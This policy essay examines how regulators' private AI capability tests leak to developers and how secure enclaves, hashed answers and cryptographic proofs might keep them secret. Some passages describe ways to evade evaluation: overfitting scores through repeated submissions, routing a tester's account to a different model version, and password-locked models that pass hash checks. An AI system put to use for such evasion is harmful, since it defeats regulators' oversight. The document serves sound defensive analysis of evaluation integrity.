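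Findings can also stay with the people who made them. For its first two years, AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Those companies could fix a safeguard at once, but officials elsewhere, legislators and foreign regulators may not have known about the problem. A regulator could share many lessons without revealing its test items, for instance by publishing guidance on how much computing power a hacking test should allow.

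## How do private tests leak, and how can they be kept useful?

A private test starts to lose its secrecy the first time a regulator uses it. Its items can reach a company through the company's own servers, through the people who write and check the items, and slowly through the scores the regulator reports. Even if the items stay secret, a company that learns the format can train on similar tasks.

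### How items reach the companies

A developer can record any question that a regulator sends to its servers. CAISI already takes this risk with PortBench. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) say in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that this risk is why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI puzzles, not the fully private set.

A tester can ask the company not to keep the questions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs ARC-AGI, requires a "zero data retention" agreement from every company whose models it tests, but it says some leakage may still happen over time. It also turns off web search during its tests, because a model could put part of a question into a search query.

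Companies have good reason to keep prompts, since some misuse only shows up across many requests. Anthropic's *Covered Models* gives this reason for storing all prompts and answers on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for at least 30 days, from 9 June 2026. ARC Prize then declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. With the next version, Anthropic introduced an option giving customers the same privacy as zero retention, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*.

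Tests of dangerous abilities are especially exposed to this kind of logging. Under the June policy, automated systems search the stored prompts for harmful content, and they should flag a regulator's questions about hacking or dangerous viruses. Anthropic can keep prompts for longer than 30 days if they are part of a safety investigation.

People can leak items too. A regulator may pay contractors to write items, experts to check the answers, and members of the public to attempt the items, which shows how hard each one is. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten people attempted each puzzle. A contractor who writes questions for a regulator may also write training problems for an AI company, and could unintentionally reuse an idea there. Dividing the work limits how much one person can leak. If 20 writers each see only their own 50 items in a test of 1,000, one careless writer exposes 5% of it.

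Leaks through employees who move to an AI company are harder to prevent. ARC Prize keeps staff with a past or pending job at an AI company out of decisions about testing that company's models, but this prevents favouritism more than leakage. A former employee probably can't recite hundreds of items, but could easily tell a new employer which skills the test covers and what kinds of answers score well. The waiting period that Salvador suggests would help if the regulator replaced much of the test in the meantime.

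Some test material is already in the training data before the regulator writes the test. If a regulator builds a coding test from bugs in open-source software, the original fixes are already online, and hiding the list of chosen bugs doesn't remove the fixes. SWE-bench Verified had this problem. The regulator can avoid it by writing new programs, or by using only bugs that developers fixed after the model's training data ended.

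### When only the format leaks

Most testers publish a few examples so that companies know what to expect. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation explains how a company could use these examples to do well on a test even if its private items never leak. The company asks a model to invent and solve more tasks in the same format, then checks the solutions with a program. It trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers and repeats the process. After millions of tasks, most private items will closely resemble something the model has practised.

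This works only if a program can check the answers, so tests of mathematics, coding and hacking are the most vulnerable. Tests that ask for laboratory instructions and need an expert grader are safer, at least until automated graders are reliable enough to replace the expert.

The foundation believes that something like this has happened to its first two benchmarks, by design or by accident. Their puzzles are grids of numbers, each standing for a colour. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or any colours, but the model's reasoning correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the model had learned from a lot of ARC data (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). They can't tell whether that was intentional or how much it raised the score.

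The foundation's third benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, replaced the grids with small games whose rules and goals the model has to work out. Scores on the semi-private games rose quickly. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*), and in July 2026 Anthropic's Opus 5 reached 30.2% (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026), nearly four times the previous record.

ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's lead to better reasoning. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5, unlike its earlier models, after the test's format became public, so training on similar games may have contributed. Guanghan Ning found a much smaller improvement over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games that Ning keeps. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did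 worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad game could be an isolated setback, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning agreed that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall. The results most likely reflect both real improvement and practice at the format, but two benchmarks aren't enough to work out how much each contributed.

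The foundation recommends that private items differ in kind from the published examples, so that practising on the examples doesn't raise scores. A regulator could publish examples that show how to submit an answer but not the range of tasks. The regulator also has to keep its private items from resembling each other. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation checks whether one program can solve two games and be no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games are probably too similar.

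### What a score gives away

Scores contain some information about the answers, even if nobody at the company ever sees an item. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) showed this for online contests in which people submit answers and see a score. Here is a slightly stronger version of its method, for a test of n yes-or-no items.

Someone who knows nothing about the subject submits k sheets of random answers. By luck, about half of them score a little above 50% and the rest a little below. Reversing every answer on the low-scoring sheets puts them above 50% as well. The average score is then

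½ + ½√(2/(πn))

With 1,000 items this is only 51.3%. The next step is to let all the sheets vote on each item and submit the majority answers. The votes combine many slightly good guesses into a better one, and the expected score is about

Φ(√(2k/(πn)))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable (the bell curve) is below x. For 1,000 items, 100 sheets give 60% and 400 sheets give 69%. On new items, the same method would still score 50%. Blum and Hardt found this pattern in a simulation with 12,000 items. The final answers did well on the 4,000 items that had produced the scores and no better than chance on the other 8,000.

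A company can't fill in answer sheets for questions it never sees, but it could get the same effect by submitting models that each use a different arbitrary formula to turn a question's text into a yes or no. It would then submit a final model that combines their answers by vote. A regulator would surely notice 400 models that answer at random. More realistically, a company would submit a real model, adjust it, and keep the changes that raised its private score, perhaps in good faith. Buchsbaum and colleagues add that a group of companies could pool their models and scores to learn about a test faster.

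The regulator can limit leaks by reporting few scores. With ten reports on 1,000 items, the voting method reaches only about 53%. The regulator also has to be careful with detailed results. If it divides the 1,000 items into 20 topics and reports a score for each, the method reaches about 64% after ten reports, because chance affects a score on 50 items much more than a score on 1,000.

Rounding scores helps only if the rounding is coarse. A random answer sheet's score on 1,000 items typically differs from 50% by about 1.6 points, so rounding to a tenth of a point hides almost nothing. If the regulator rounds to the nearest ten points, nearly every random sheet gets the same reported score. But a company that finds a model with a score close to a rounding boundary can still learn from small changes that move the score across it.

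Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, reports a new score only when it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats that previous best. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe a method that would suit a regulator checking companies' results. If the private score is close to the company's own, the regulator says only that they agree. If it isn't, the regulator gives the private score with random noise added.

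Short replies are safer because they give the company fewer ways to adapt. Dwork and colleagues show that if all the earlier replies fit into b bits, the chance that the next result is misleading is at most 2ᵇ times the chance on a fresh test. On a fresh test of 2,000 items, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a score is off by more than five percentage points to about 0.009%. Ten pass-or-fail replies take ten bits, which multiplies this limit by 1,024 and raises it to about 9%. Ten exact scores take about 110 bits, which raises the limit above 100%, too high to be useful.

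Stronger guarantees need tests far larger than any regulator could write. Buchsbaum and colleagues prove that n items can check roughly n² models if the regulator returns only a pass or fail, slightly randomised. But with the constants in their theorem, telling models ten points above the pass mark from models ten points below it, with 90% confidence, takes about six million items. The Ladder would need a million items to keep its error to one point, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015). Hardt's randomised version, in *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), would reduce that to about 100,000, if one ignores the constants in both formulas. The Ladder also fails if a participant can open a new account for each submission, as a company might through subsidiaries.

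These are worst cases, and actual contests have leaked much less. Blum and Hardt reanalysed one with 200 teams, 1,785 scored submissions and a public ranking based on 3,600 items, and found little sign of inflated scores. For a regulator that tests a few models a year, score reports are therefore a minor problem compared with logged prompts. An exact score on 1,000 yes-or-no items contains at most about 10 bits of information, and the full answer key contains 1,000 bits, so nobody could work out the whole key from fewer than about 100 scores. One logged run gives the company all 1,000 questions, and its staff can look up the answers.

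### What the remedies stop and cost

| Remedy | What it helps against | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-use forms | Logged items and repeated scores | Training on the format | A complete new test each time |
| Rotating item bank | Rapid exposure of the whole test | Companies that log every run | A large bank and careful records |
| Generated variants | Memorised answers | Training on similar variants | Checking that variants are equally hard |
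| Tiers of secrecy | Exposure of the most secret items | Leaks from the tiers in regular use | Several matched sets |
| Marker strings | Accidental training on test files | Deliberate training and copied questions | Very little |

Single-use forms are the safest choice. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) in effect recommends them by advising contest organisers to judge contestants only on items that have never been used to report a score. The SAT, an American college entrance exam, works this way. In 2017, its organisers tested 1.8 million students with only seven forms, since everyone tested on a given date took the same one. AI companies finish their models at different times, so a regulator would have to set fixed test dates and delay some releases, or write a new form for nearly every model. The regulator could publish each form after use, which would let outsiders check the items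 for faults but would also show companies the format.

A rotating bank costs less, but it can give a false sense of safety. Suppose a regulator has 2,000 items and picks 200 at random for each test of a company's models. If the company logs every item it receives, it will have about 41% of the bank after five tests and 65% after ten. If training on the logged items raises its models' scores on them by 40 points, the sixth result will be about 16 points too high. The same 2,000 items could have supplied ten tests with no repeats. Rotation therefore makes sense mainly when the regulator trusts the company's promise not to keep prompts, or needs some repeated items to measure a trend.

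Generated variants change the numbers, names or rules in an existing item. They are easy to make, and a model that has memorised the old answer can't pass by repeating it. But the company can generate variants too, and Opoku and Banahene's experiment showed that training on the original wording of a problem also helps with reworded versions. Variants are most useful when they change the steps needed to solve the task, but these are almost as hard to write as new items.

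ARC Prize divides its test items into tiers to limit how many people see each one. For ARC-AGI-2, anyone can download the public evaluation set, companies' servers receive the semi-private set, and only a few trusted parties have access to the private set. ARC Prize has matched the sets' difficulty to within about one percentage point, so scores on them are comparable. The private set is the best protected and also the hardest to use. ARC Prize can use it to rank programs in its own contest, but couldn't use it on o3 while that model ran only on OpenAI's servers.

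A marker string is a long random code that the regulator puts in every file of a test. A company that wants to keep the test out of its training data can search for the code and delete the files that contain it, and a tester can later check whether a model can complete the code. The marker doesn't stop a dishonest company, and it fails if someone copies a question without it. The regulator also shouldn't include the marker in the prompts it sends to a company's servers, because the company or the model could then recognise the test.

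### Can a regulator detect a leak?

ARC Prize watches the gap between models' scores on its public and semi-private tasks. Companies can train on the public tasks freely, so a shrinking gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked. But the gap also shrinks when models get better at both sets of tasks. Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private tasks, so its public score could be at most 2.5 points higher.

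The foundation also compares an open-source program's scores on the two sets before accepting its result. On ARC-AGI-2, the scores must be within 3 points of each other, which is a strict limit for sets of 120 puzzles. If both sets were random samples from the same pool, a program that could solve half the pool without leaked answers would meet the limit only a little over a third of the time. Matching the difficulty of the sets should improve those odds. ARC Prize allows a gap of 10 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3, where the public and semi-private tasks differ more in difficulty. With limits that wide, the check would miss a fairly large leak.

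A regulator could get a cleaner comparison by randomly splitting each new batch of items, using one half and sealing the other. The halves would be equally hard on average, so if later models did much better on the used half, a leak would be the most likely explanation. For a model that scores around 50%, a check with 250 items in each half would detect a leak that raised the score by 12 or 13 points about 80% of the time. Detecting a 5-point leak as reliably would take about 1,600 items in each half. The check uses up the sealed items if the regulator has to send them to the company's servers.

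Statistical detection works for large leaks but is unreliable for small ones. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that nothing leaked, as Opoku and Banahene's simulated audits also suggest.

Reading a model's output can provide evidence that scores can't, as the colours in Gemini 3's reasoning did. A regulator could trace leaks by giving each contractor and company a copy of the test with different harmless details, such as file names. If a model later reproduced one of those details without having seen it in the prompt, the regulator would know which copy had leaked, but not whether anyone had leaked it on purpose.

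### Replacing items or keeping a trend

Replacing a test protects its secrecy but makes the next score harder to compare with the last. ARC Prize releases a new version about once a year and accepts this loss of comparability. In July 2026, Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, but those scores don't show how a later model's 50% on ARC-AGI-3 would compare with an earlier model's 50% on ARC-AGI-2. A regulator with a pass mark written into its rules can't accept the same loss, because it needs scores to be comparable from year to year.

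A regulator that replaces a test can still compare new scores with old ones by giving both tests to the same model, but each conversion between the tests adds some error. Suppose model A scores 60% on the old test and 45% on the new one, and a later model B takes only the new test and scores 58%. Using the item response formula that CAISI uses, and assuming for simplicity that the items within each test are equally hard, we can estimate that B would have scored about 72% on the old test. If each test has 500 items, the conversion alone adds a standard error of about 2.6 points. After four replacements, that standard error grows to about 5 points.

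A leak in the old test does more lasting damage. If 5 of A's 60 points came from leaked items, the new test looks harder than it is, and B gets too much credit. B's converted score should be 67%, not 72%. Later models' converted scores will contain the same error, even though none of those models has seen a leaked item. The regulator should therefore link the tests while the old one is still fairly fresh, using a model that can't have trained on the old test.

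A change in the test software can also make new scores incomparable with old ones. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games when it had to rely on its own visible notes, and 99.9% on the same games with OpenAI's method of preserving its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize now reports the two set-ups separately. A regulator that improves its elicitation should likewise run both the old and new set-ups for a while.

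A regulator could reasonably compromise by reserving a small set of items for tracking trends and running them only where the company can't record them. It can already do this with open-weight models by running them on its own computers. It would use any item it sends to a company's servers only once. If it can't do both, it should give up tracking trends first, because it can reconstruct a trend later by running new items on old models. To be able to do that with closed models, it would have to require companies to preserve old versions and make them available for testing.

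## How can a secret test be run on a company's secret model?

A company rarely lets the weights of its best model leave its own computers, so a regulator with a private test usually has to send the test items to the company. Either the regulator must risk showing the company its test, or the company must risk giving the regulator its model. Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem.

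### What each side hides and needs

The company wants to protect the model's weights, which for the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to produce. It also wants to hide the architecture, the training data and methods, and the details of its safeguards. The regulator wants to hide its test items and sometimes its scoring method. Some items are dangerous in themselves, such as weapons questions based on secret intelligence.

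The regulator needs to know exactly which version of the model it is testing. To measure dangerous abilities, it also needs a version without safeguards, because a model may refuse to do something it is able to do. The company needs assurance that the testers are staying within agreed limits and protecting what they learn. The easiest way to get that assurance is to watch the test, but this would reveal the test items to the company.

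Bucknall and colleagues use sets to describe the problem. P_M is the information that the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and R_E is the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. There is a privacy problem if these two sets overlap (P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅). Similarly, P_E is the information that the evaluator wants to hide from the owner, and R_M is the information that the owner requires from the evaluator. The problem is mutual if both pairs overlap.

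The paper reverses the roles when explaining the first overlap. It describes the owner as wanting to know something that the evaluator hides, but by the paper's own definitions, the evaluator needs something that the owner hides. The error doesn't affect the argument, since a mutual problem requires both overlaps.

The definition has a more serious gap, because it covers only information that the other side needs. A company doesn't need to read the test items to have its model tested, but it gets them because it runs the computers. A private test can therefore leak even when there is no mutual problem under the definition.

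Hiding the test also makes it harder for the company to help the testers. After an outside team, now called METR, audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the team find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about the team's approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a company can instead give testers more information about the model. This would often work, since an engineer can explain how to get a model to perform at its best without seeing the questions.

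### Who could see what

The table compares seven arrangements. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. Hashing turns an answer into a code that can't be reversed, although people can still guess an answer and check whether it produces the same code.

| Arrangement | Who could see the items | Who could see the weights | Who could see the model's answers |
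|---|---|---|---|
| Company's ordinary service | Regulator and company | Company | Regulator and company |
| Company's service with logging off | Regulator, and the company if it breaks its promise | Company | Regulator, and the company if it breaks its promise |
| Weights handed to the regulator | Regulator | Company and regulator | Regulator |
| Trusted third party | Regulator and third party | Company and third party | Third party, and anyone it tells |
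| Secure enclave | Regulator | Company | Whoever the two sides agree on |
| Hashed answers | Everyone sees the questions, but only the experts see the correct answers | Company | Company |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Regulator and company | Company | Regulator and company |

### Testing on the company's servers

Outside testers commonly use the company's ordinary service, sometimes with higher usage limits. The company then receives every test item and knows which account belongs to the tester. Volkswagen had to write software that recognised an emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, but a company that hosts its own model could simply connect the regulator's account to a different version.

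Once the model is on sale, a regulator could reduce this risk by testing through accounts that look like ordinary customers'. The company would still receive the items but would find it harder to recognise them as a test.

If a company agrees to switch off logging, the tester has to trust it to do so. The test items still reach the company's servers as readable text, and Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outside tester could verify that nobody keeps a copy. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), writing for Google in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that such promises and contracts have long kept test prompts confidential. That may be true, but outsiders have little way of checking it. A regulator with inspection powers could search the company's storage and fine it for a breach. This would discourage deliberate copying, but an accidental copy in an engineer's debugging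 file could still go unnoticed.

### Moving the model out of the company

If the regulator has the model's weights, it can run the test on its own computers, as CAISI does with Chinese open-weight models. Companies with closed models have strong reasons to refuse to hand over their weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-funded report from a British defence institute, lists model theft, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that outlasts the test among the risks of outside testing. A regulator that held the weights of every leading model would be an especially attractive target for thieves.

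A trusted third party could take the model's weights from the company and the test items from the regulator, run the test, report the score and delete everything. An inspector could do the same inside the company's data centre, which would avoid moving a very large model. The company and the regulator would no longer have to trust each other, but both would have to trust someone who could see both the model and the test. Bucknall and colleagues add that companies may not want to give up that much control.

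### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026, NIST opened a testing programme called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in which it acts much like a trusted third party. A data provider, such as a laboratory, gives NIST a task and a dataset that nobody else can get. A company or research group submits a model. NIST runs the test itself, so the data provider learns how well the model does the task without showing its data to the model's developer.

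In the first three tests, a model interprets images, and none of the tests measures a dangerous ability. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials with measurements from quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices that can hold single electrons), 10,000 with pictures of stretches of human DNA, and 3,000 with frames from public-safety video.

The programme launched with results from a single model, which NIST calls "Example Model 1". On the DNA test, the model has to judge whether a set of genetic variants was identified correctly. NIST's *AITE Test Results* reports an average error rate of 56% (interval 55% to 57%), slightly worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

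NIST publishes every result with the name of the organisation that submitted the model, but participation is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad score can stay out. According to its *FAQs*, NIST protects submitted models and data as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive material that isn't classified. Some companies might want stronger protection for their best model. NIST hopes to offer hundreds of tests eventually, but AITE hasn't yet shown that leading AI companies will hand over their weights.

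### How a secure enclave works

An enclave replaces the trusted third party with hardware. The process has six steps, as Trask, Messing and colleagues explain in *Double Blind Evals* (2026):

1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
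2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory.
3. The chip calculates a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each piece of software it loads and signs the list. This signed list is called an attestation.
4. The company and the regulator each check the signature and compare the fingerprints with those of the software they agreed to use. If the source code is public, either side can rebuild the software and calculate the fingerprints itself.
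5. The company sends in the weights and the regulator sends in the items, both encrypted.
6. The software runs the test, sends the result to whoever the two sides agreed on, and shuts the enclave down.

This is enough only if both sides can read all the software. The company's code for running the model may contain trade secrets, and so may the regulator's code for grading answers, but hidden code could copy the test items and send them out. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side hide parts of its code, while a program checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, such as adding numbers, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

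### What the enclave trials found

In a 2024 trial, AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a biology dataset. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent the rest of the time writing and approving the code, even though they were all on a call together. Neither side had a real secret to protect, and the tester could see the model's architecture.

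In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of running Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, in an Amazon enclave. The enclave ran on ordinary processors rather than the graphics chips (GPUs) that large models normally use. To save memory, they stored the weights at 4-bit precision instead of the 16-bit they used on the GPU.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processors, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
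|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU, and the enclave costs about 48 times as much. (The paper gives 21.7 times, but by its own figures this is the ratio for ordinary processors without an enclave.) The enclave itself slightly more than doubles the cost, and the slow processors account for the rest. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves on GPUs could cut the total to about five times the normal cost.

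The model also scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU in the enclave than on the GPU, probably in large part because of the lower precision. A regulator that can test only a compressed copy may underestimate what the full model can do.

The 2026 trial was the first with real secrets on both sides. Google put Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models, in an enclave on a single Nvidia H100 GPU. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested it with unreleased prompts from the benchmark consortium MLCommons on subjects such as cyberattacks and weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own private prompts. The testers could not see the weights and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

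Trask and colleagues, most of whom work at Google or OpenMined, don't report scores, running time, cost or model size. They cite an Nvidia figure of less than 5% for the slowdown an enclave causes, but didn't measure the slowdown themselves.

The team acknowledges several weaknesses in the set-up. Google's software for running the model included proprietary parts that the team could neither fully inspect nor restrict to the approved list, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders couldn't reproduce every piece of the enclave's system software. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. An enclave is supposed to stay private unless the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer work together to break it, but in this trial the cloud provider also owned the model, so AVERI still had to trust Google for part of the protection. A regulator could insist on another cloud provider, but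 the company would then have to trust that provider with its weights.

Enclaves can also have ordinary security faults. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of a service that uses enclaves to process private messages. The auditors found 28 issues, eight severe enough that attackers might have bypassed the privacy protections. Schnabl and colleagues point out that running the same test in two brands of enclave would make the result more trustworthy. However, it would also make the secrets less safe, because a fault in either brand could expose them.

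Larger models need more than one chip. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least 13 chips like the 80-gigabyte one in the Google trial. Trask and colleagues say their next step is enclaves that span many chips. The three trials used only prompts and answers, while a long hacking test would also need tools and a simulated network inside the enclave.

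Agreeing on the code may still take longer than running it. Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck. A regulator could probably save much of that time by using the same approved software for every company. CAISI is working with OpenMined to run evaluations with PySyft, the software used to manage approvals in the 2024 and 2026 trials.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious approach, which is still only a design. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks what goes in and out. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys. The second processor could certify test results, even between rival countries. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that early versions may be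 less secure.

### Hashed answers and cryptographic proofs

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing a test's questions with hashes of the correct answers, so that an auditor doesn't have to publish an answer key on a subject such as biological weapons. Experts write questions with short, exact answers, such as the standard name of a chemical, and hash each answer together with its question. Other experts then answer the same questions, and the auditor keeps the questions on which the hashes agree. Anyone can then give these questions to a model, hash its answers the same way and count the matches.

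A regulator's private test needs to keep its questions secret, but this approach lets the company read them, pay experts to answer them and train its next model on the results.

The correct answers also have to be hard to guess. Bricman suggests a hash function so slow that one processor core can check only about one guess a minute. Someone with a list of 100,000 chemicals would need 69 days to try them all on one core, but less than two hours on 1,000 cores. If a model could narrow the list to 100 likely names, one core could check them in less than two hours. For a question with four answer options, one core could try them all in four minutes.

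A zero-knowledge proof addresses a different danger, that the company invents the answers or swaps in another model. The company first commits to a particular set of weights by publishing a code derived from them. It then runs the test items and attaches a mathematical proof that the answers came from those weights. The regulator can check the proof without learning the weights. But the company still reads the items, and Bucknall and colleagues note that two published designs assume the company can see the whole audit. Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs as orders of magnitude slower than their own method.

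Other kinds of cryptography could in principle hide both secrets. Buchsbaum and colleagues, who proved that a maker can beat any test it knows, suggested using secure computation to hide the test. In secure computation, two parties exchange encrypted messages and calculate a joint result without seeing each other's inputs. The company would supply the weights and the regulator the test items, and the computation would reveal only the score. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) expect that privacy tools of this general kind will have to become more efficient before testers can rely on them for large models.

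### Is the tested model the one the company releases?

A private test is of little use if the company then releases a different model. An enclave can calculate a hash of the weights it tests, and changing even one weight changes the hash. But the regulator also needs the released model's hash to compare, and an ordinary online service provides no proof of which weights produced its answers.

Schnabl and colleagues would solve this by running the public service in enclaves too. The testing enclave first publishes a signed record that links the hashes of the model and the test to the score. When the company later starts its public service, each enclave hashes the weights it has loaded and stops if the hash doesn't match the record. Users get a signed statement with each answer, so a regulator could check the service by using it like any other customer. Microsoft already offers a related confidential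 service, with a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

Requiring matching hashes can be too strict. If a company compresses a model to make it cheaper to run, the hash changes even if the model behaves almost identically. The enclave can certify that the compressed copy was made from the tested original, but the copy could still be less capable or have weaker safeguards.

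Matching hashes can also give false reassurance. A password-locked model of the kind *Certified Safe* describes would pass the hash check, because the tested and released files would be identical. And a hash of the weights doesn't cover the filters, tools and instructions that the company adds around the model, so the regulator needs a record of those too.

Sometimes the tested version is supposed to differ from the released one. A regulator may want to measure dangerous abilities on a version that has no safeguards and that the company never intends to sell. The regulator should then test the released version too, and record the hashes of both.

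Without enclaves, the regulator has weaker evidence. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identification number. This would reveal nothing about the model, but the regulator would have to trust the company to use the numbers honestly. The regulator could also compare the probabilities that two copies assign to the next token, which avoids most of the randomness that makes ordinary answers hard to compare. But researchers have used such probabilities to work out hidden details of a model's architecture, so a company may refuse to provide them.

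### Who has a right to test?

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a legal right to test general-purpose AI models. The Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance with the Act when the company's documents don't settle the question, or to investigate serious, large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Commission can request access to a model through the company's online interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can fine a company that refuses. It can also appoint independent experts to do the testing.

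This power is narrower than the one in *Certified Safe*, because it doesn't require every new model to pass a government test before release. Article 92 leaves the detailed procedure to an implementing regulation and does not itself forbid a company from recording the test. If the Commission tested a model through the company's ordinary interface, it would have the same leakage problem as any other tester.

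Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but the code doesn't define "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. At the lowest, testers can only send prompts and read answers. At the middle level, they can also see some of the model's internal workings and get substantial information about it. At the highest, they have full access to the internals and can retrain the model. Each step up makes it easier to find hidden abilities but exposes more of the company's secrets.

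In the United States, CAISI relies on voluntary agreements with developers, as Hurel and colleagues report. In May 2026, NIST announced an expansion of these agreements, which cover testing before release, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* (2026).

AISI in Britain also depends on companies' cooperation. This has given it access to many models, but sometimes only briefly. It had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Charnock and colleagues note, while its earlier work to improve the software around a single model took two weeks. When Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, AISI was the only non-American body given access to assess its safety, according to CEPA, a policy institute in Washington. Other governments had to rely on what Anthropic, AISI and the Americans told them.

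When testing is voluntary, testers have little bargaining power because a company that dislikes their terms can refuse. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly written legal requirement could instead force companies to give access without enough security. A law that gives a regulator the right to test should therefore require the regulator to protect the model's weights and forbid the company from keeping the test items.

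## Who should build the tests, and what do they cost?

A government could probably run a modest set of private tests for about $17 million a year. Most of that would go to permanent staff and computing, and much less to the test items. The government doesn't have to write every item itself, but anyone who writes an item will know what it contains, so hiring the cheapest author isn't always the best choice.

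### A worked annual budget

Test makers usually publish how many items they wrote but rarely what they paid for them. The test sizes in the budget below therefore come from real tests where possible, but the prices are assumptions.

DualChem, a chemistry benchmark discussed below, has 600 questions, and the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, which studies biological risks, has 322. Suppose a regulator wants 1,200 expert questions and 60 software environments for hacking and programming tasks, and tests 15 models a year, about AISI's average in its first two years.

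An expert paid $150 an hour spends six hours writing each question. Two others each spend two hours checking it, and three more each spend an hour answering it to show how well people do. That makes 13 hours of work, or $1,950 a question. An environment costs $30,000, including checks and attempts by people.

The regulator also studies how much models help novices. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the hardest tasks took participants up to 13 hours. Running ten such studies a year, each paying 100 people $50 an hour for 13 hours, would cost $650,000. The regulator has to keep running new studies because some of the participants have to work with current models.

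If computing costs $1 for each attempt at a question and $60 for each attempt at an environment, five attempts at every question and ten at every environment cost $42,000 per model. If elicitation adds four times that amount, the total computing cost is $210,000 per model.

| Cost, in millions of dollars | First year | Later year, nothing replaced | Later year, a third replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
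| Writing questions | 1.08 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Checking questions | 0.72 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Experts' answers for comparison | 0.54 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Software environments | 1.80 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Studies with novices | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Computing for 15 models | 3.15 | 3.15 | 3.15 |
| Security (separate servers, vetting, inspections) | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 40 permanent staff at $250,000 each | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
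| Total | 19.44 | 15.30 | 16.68 |

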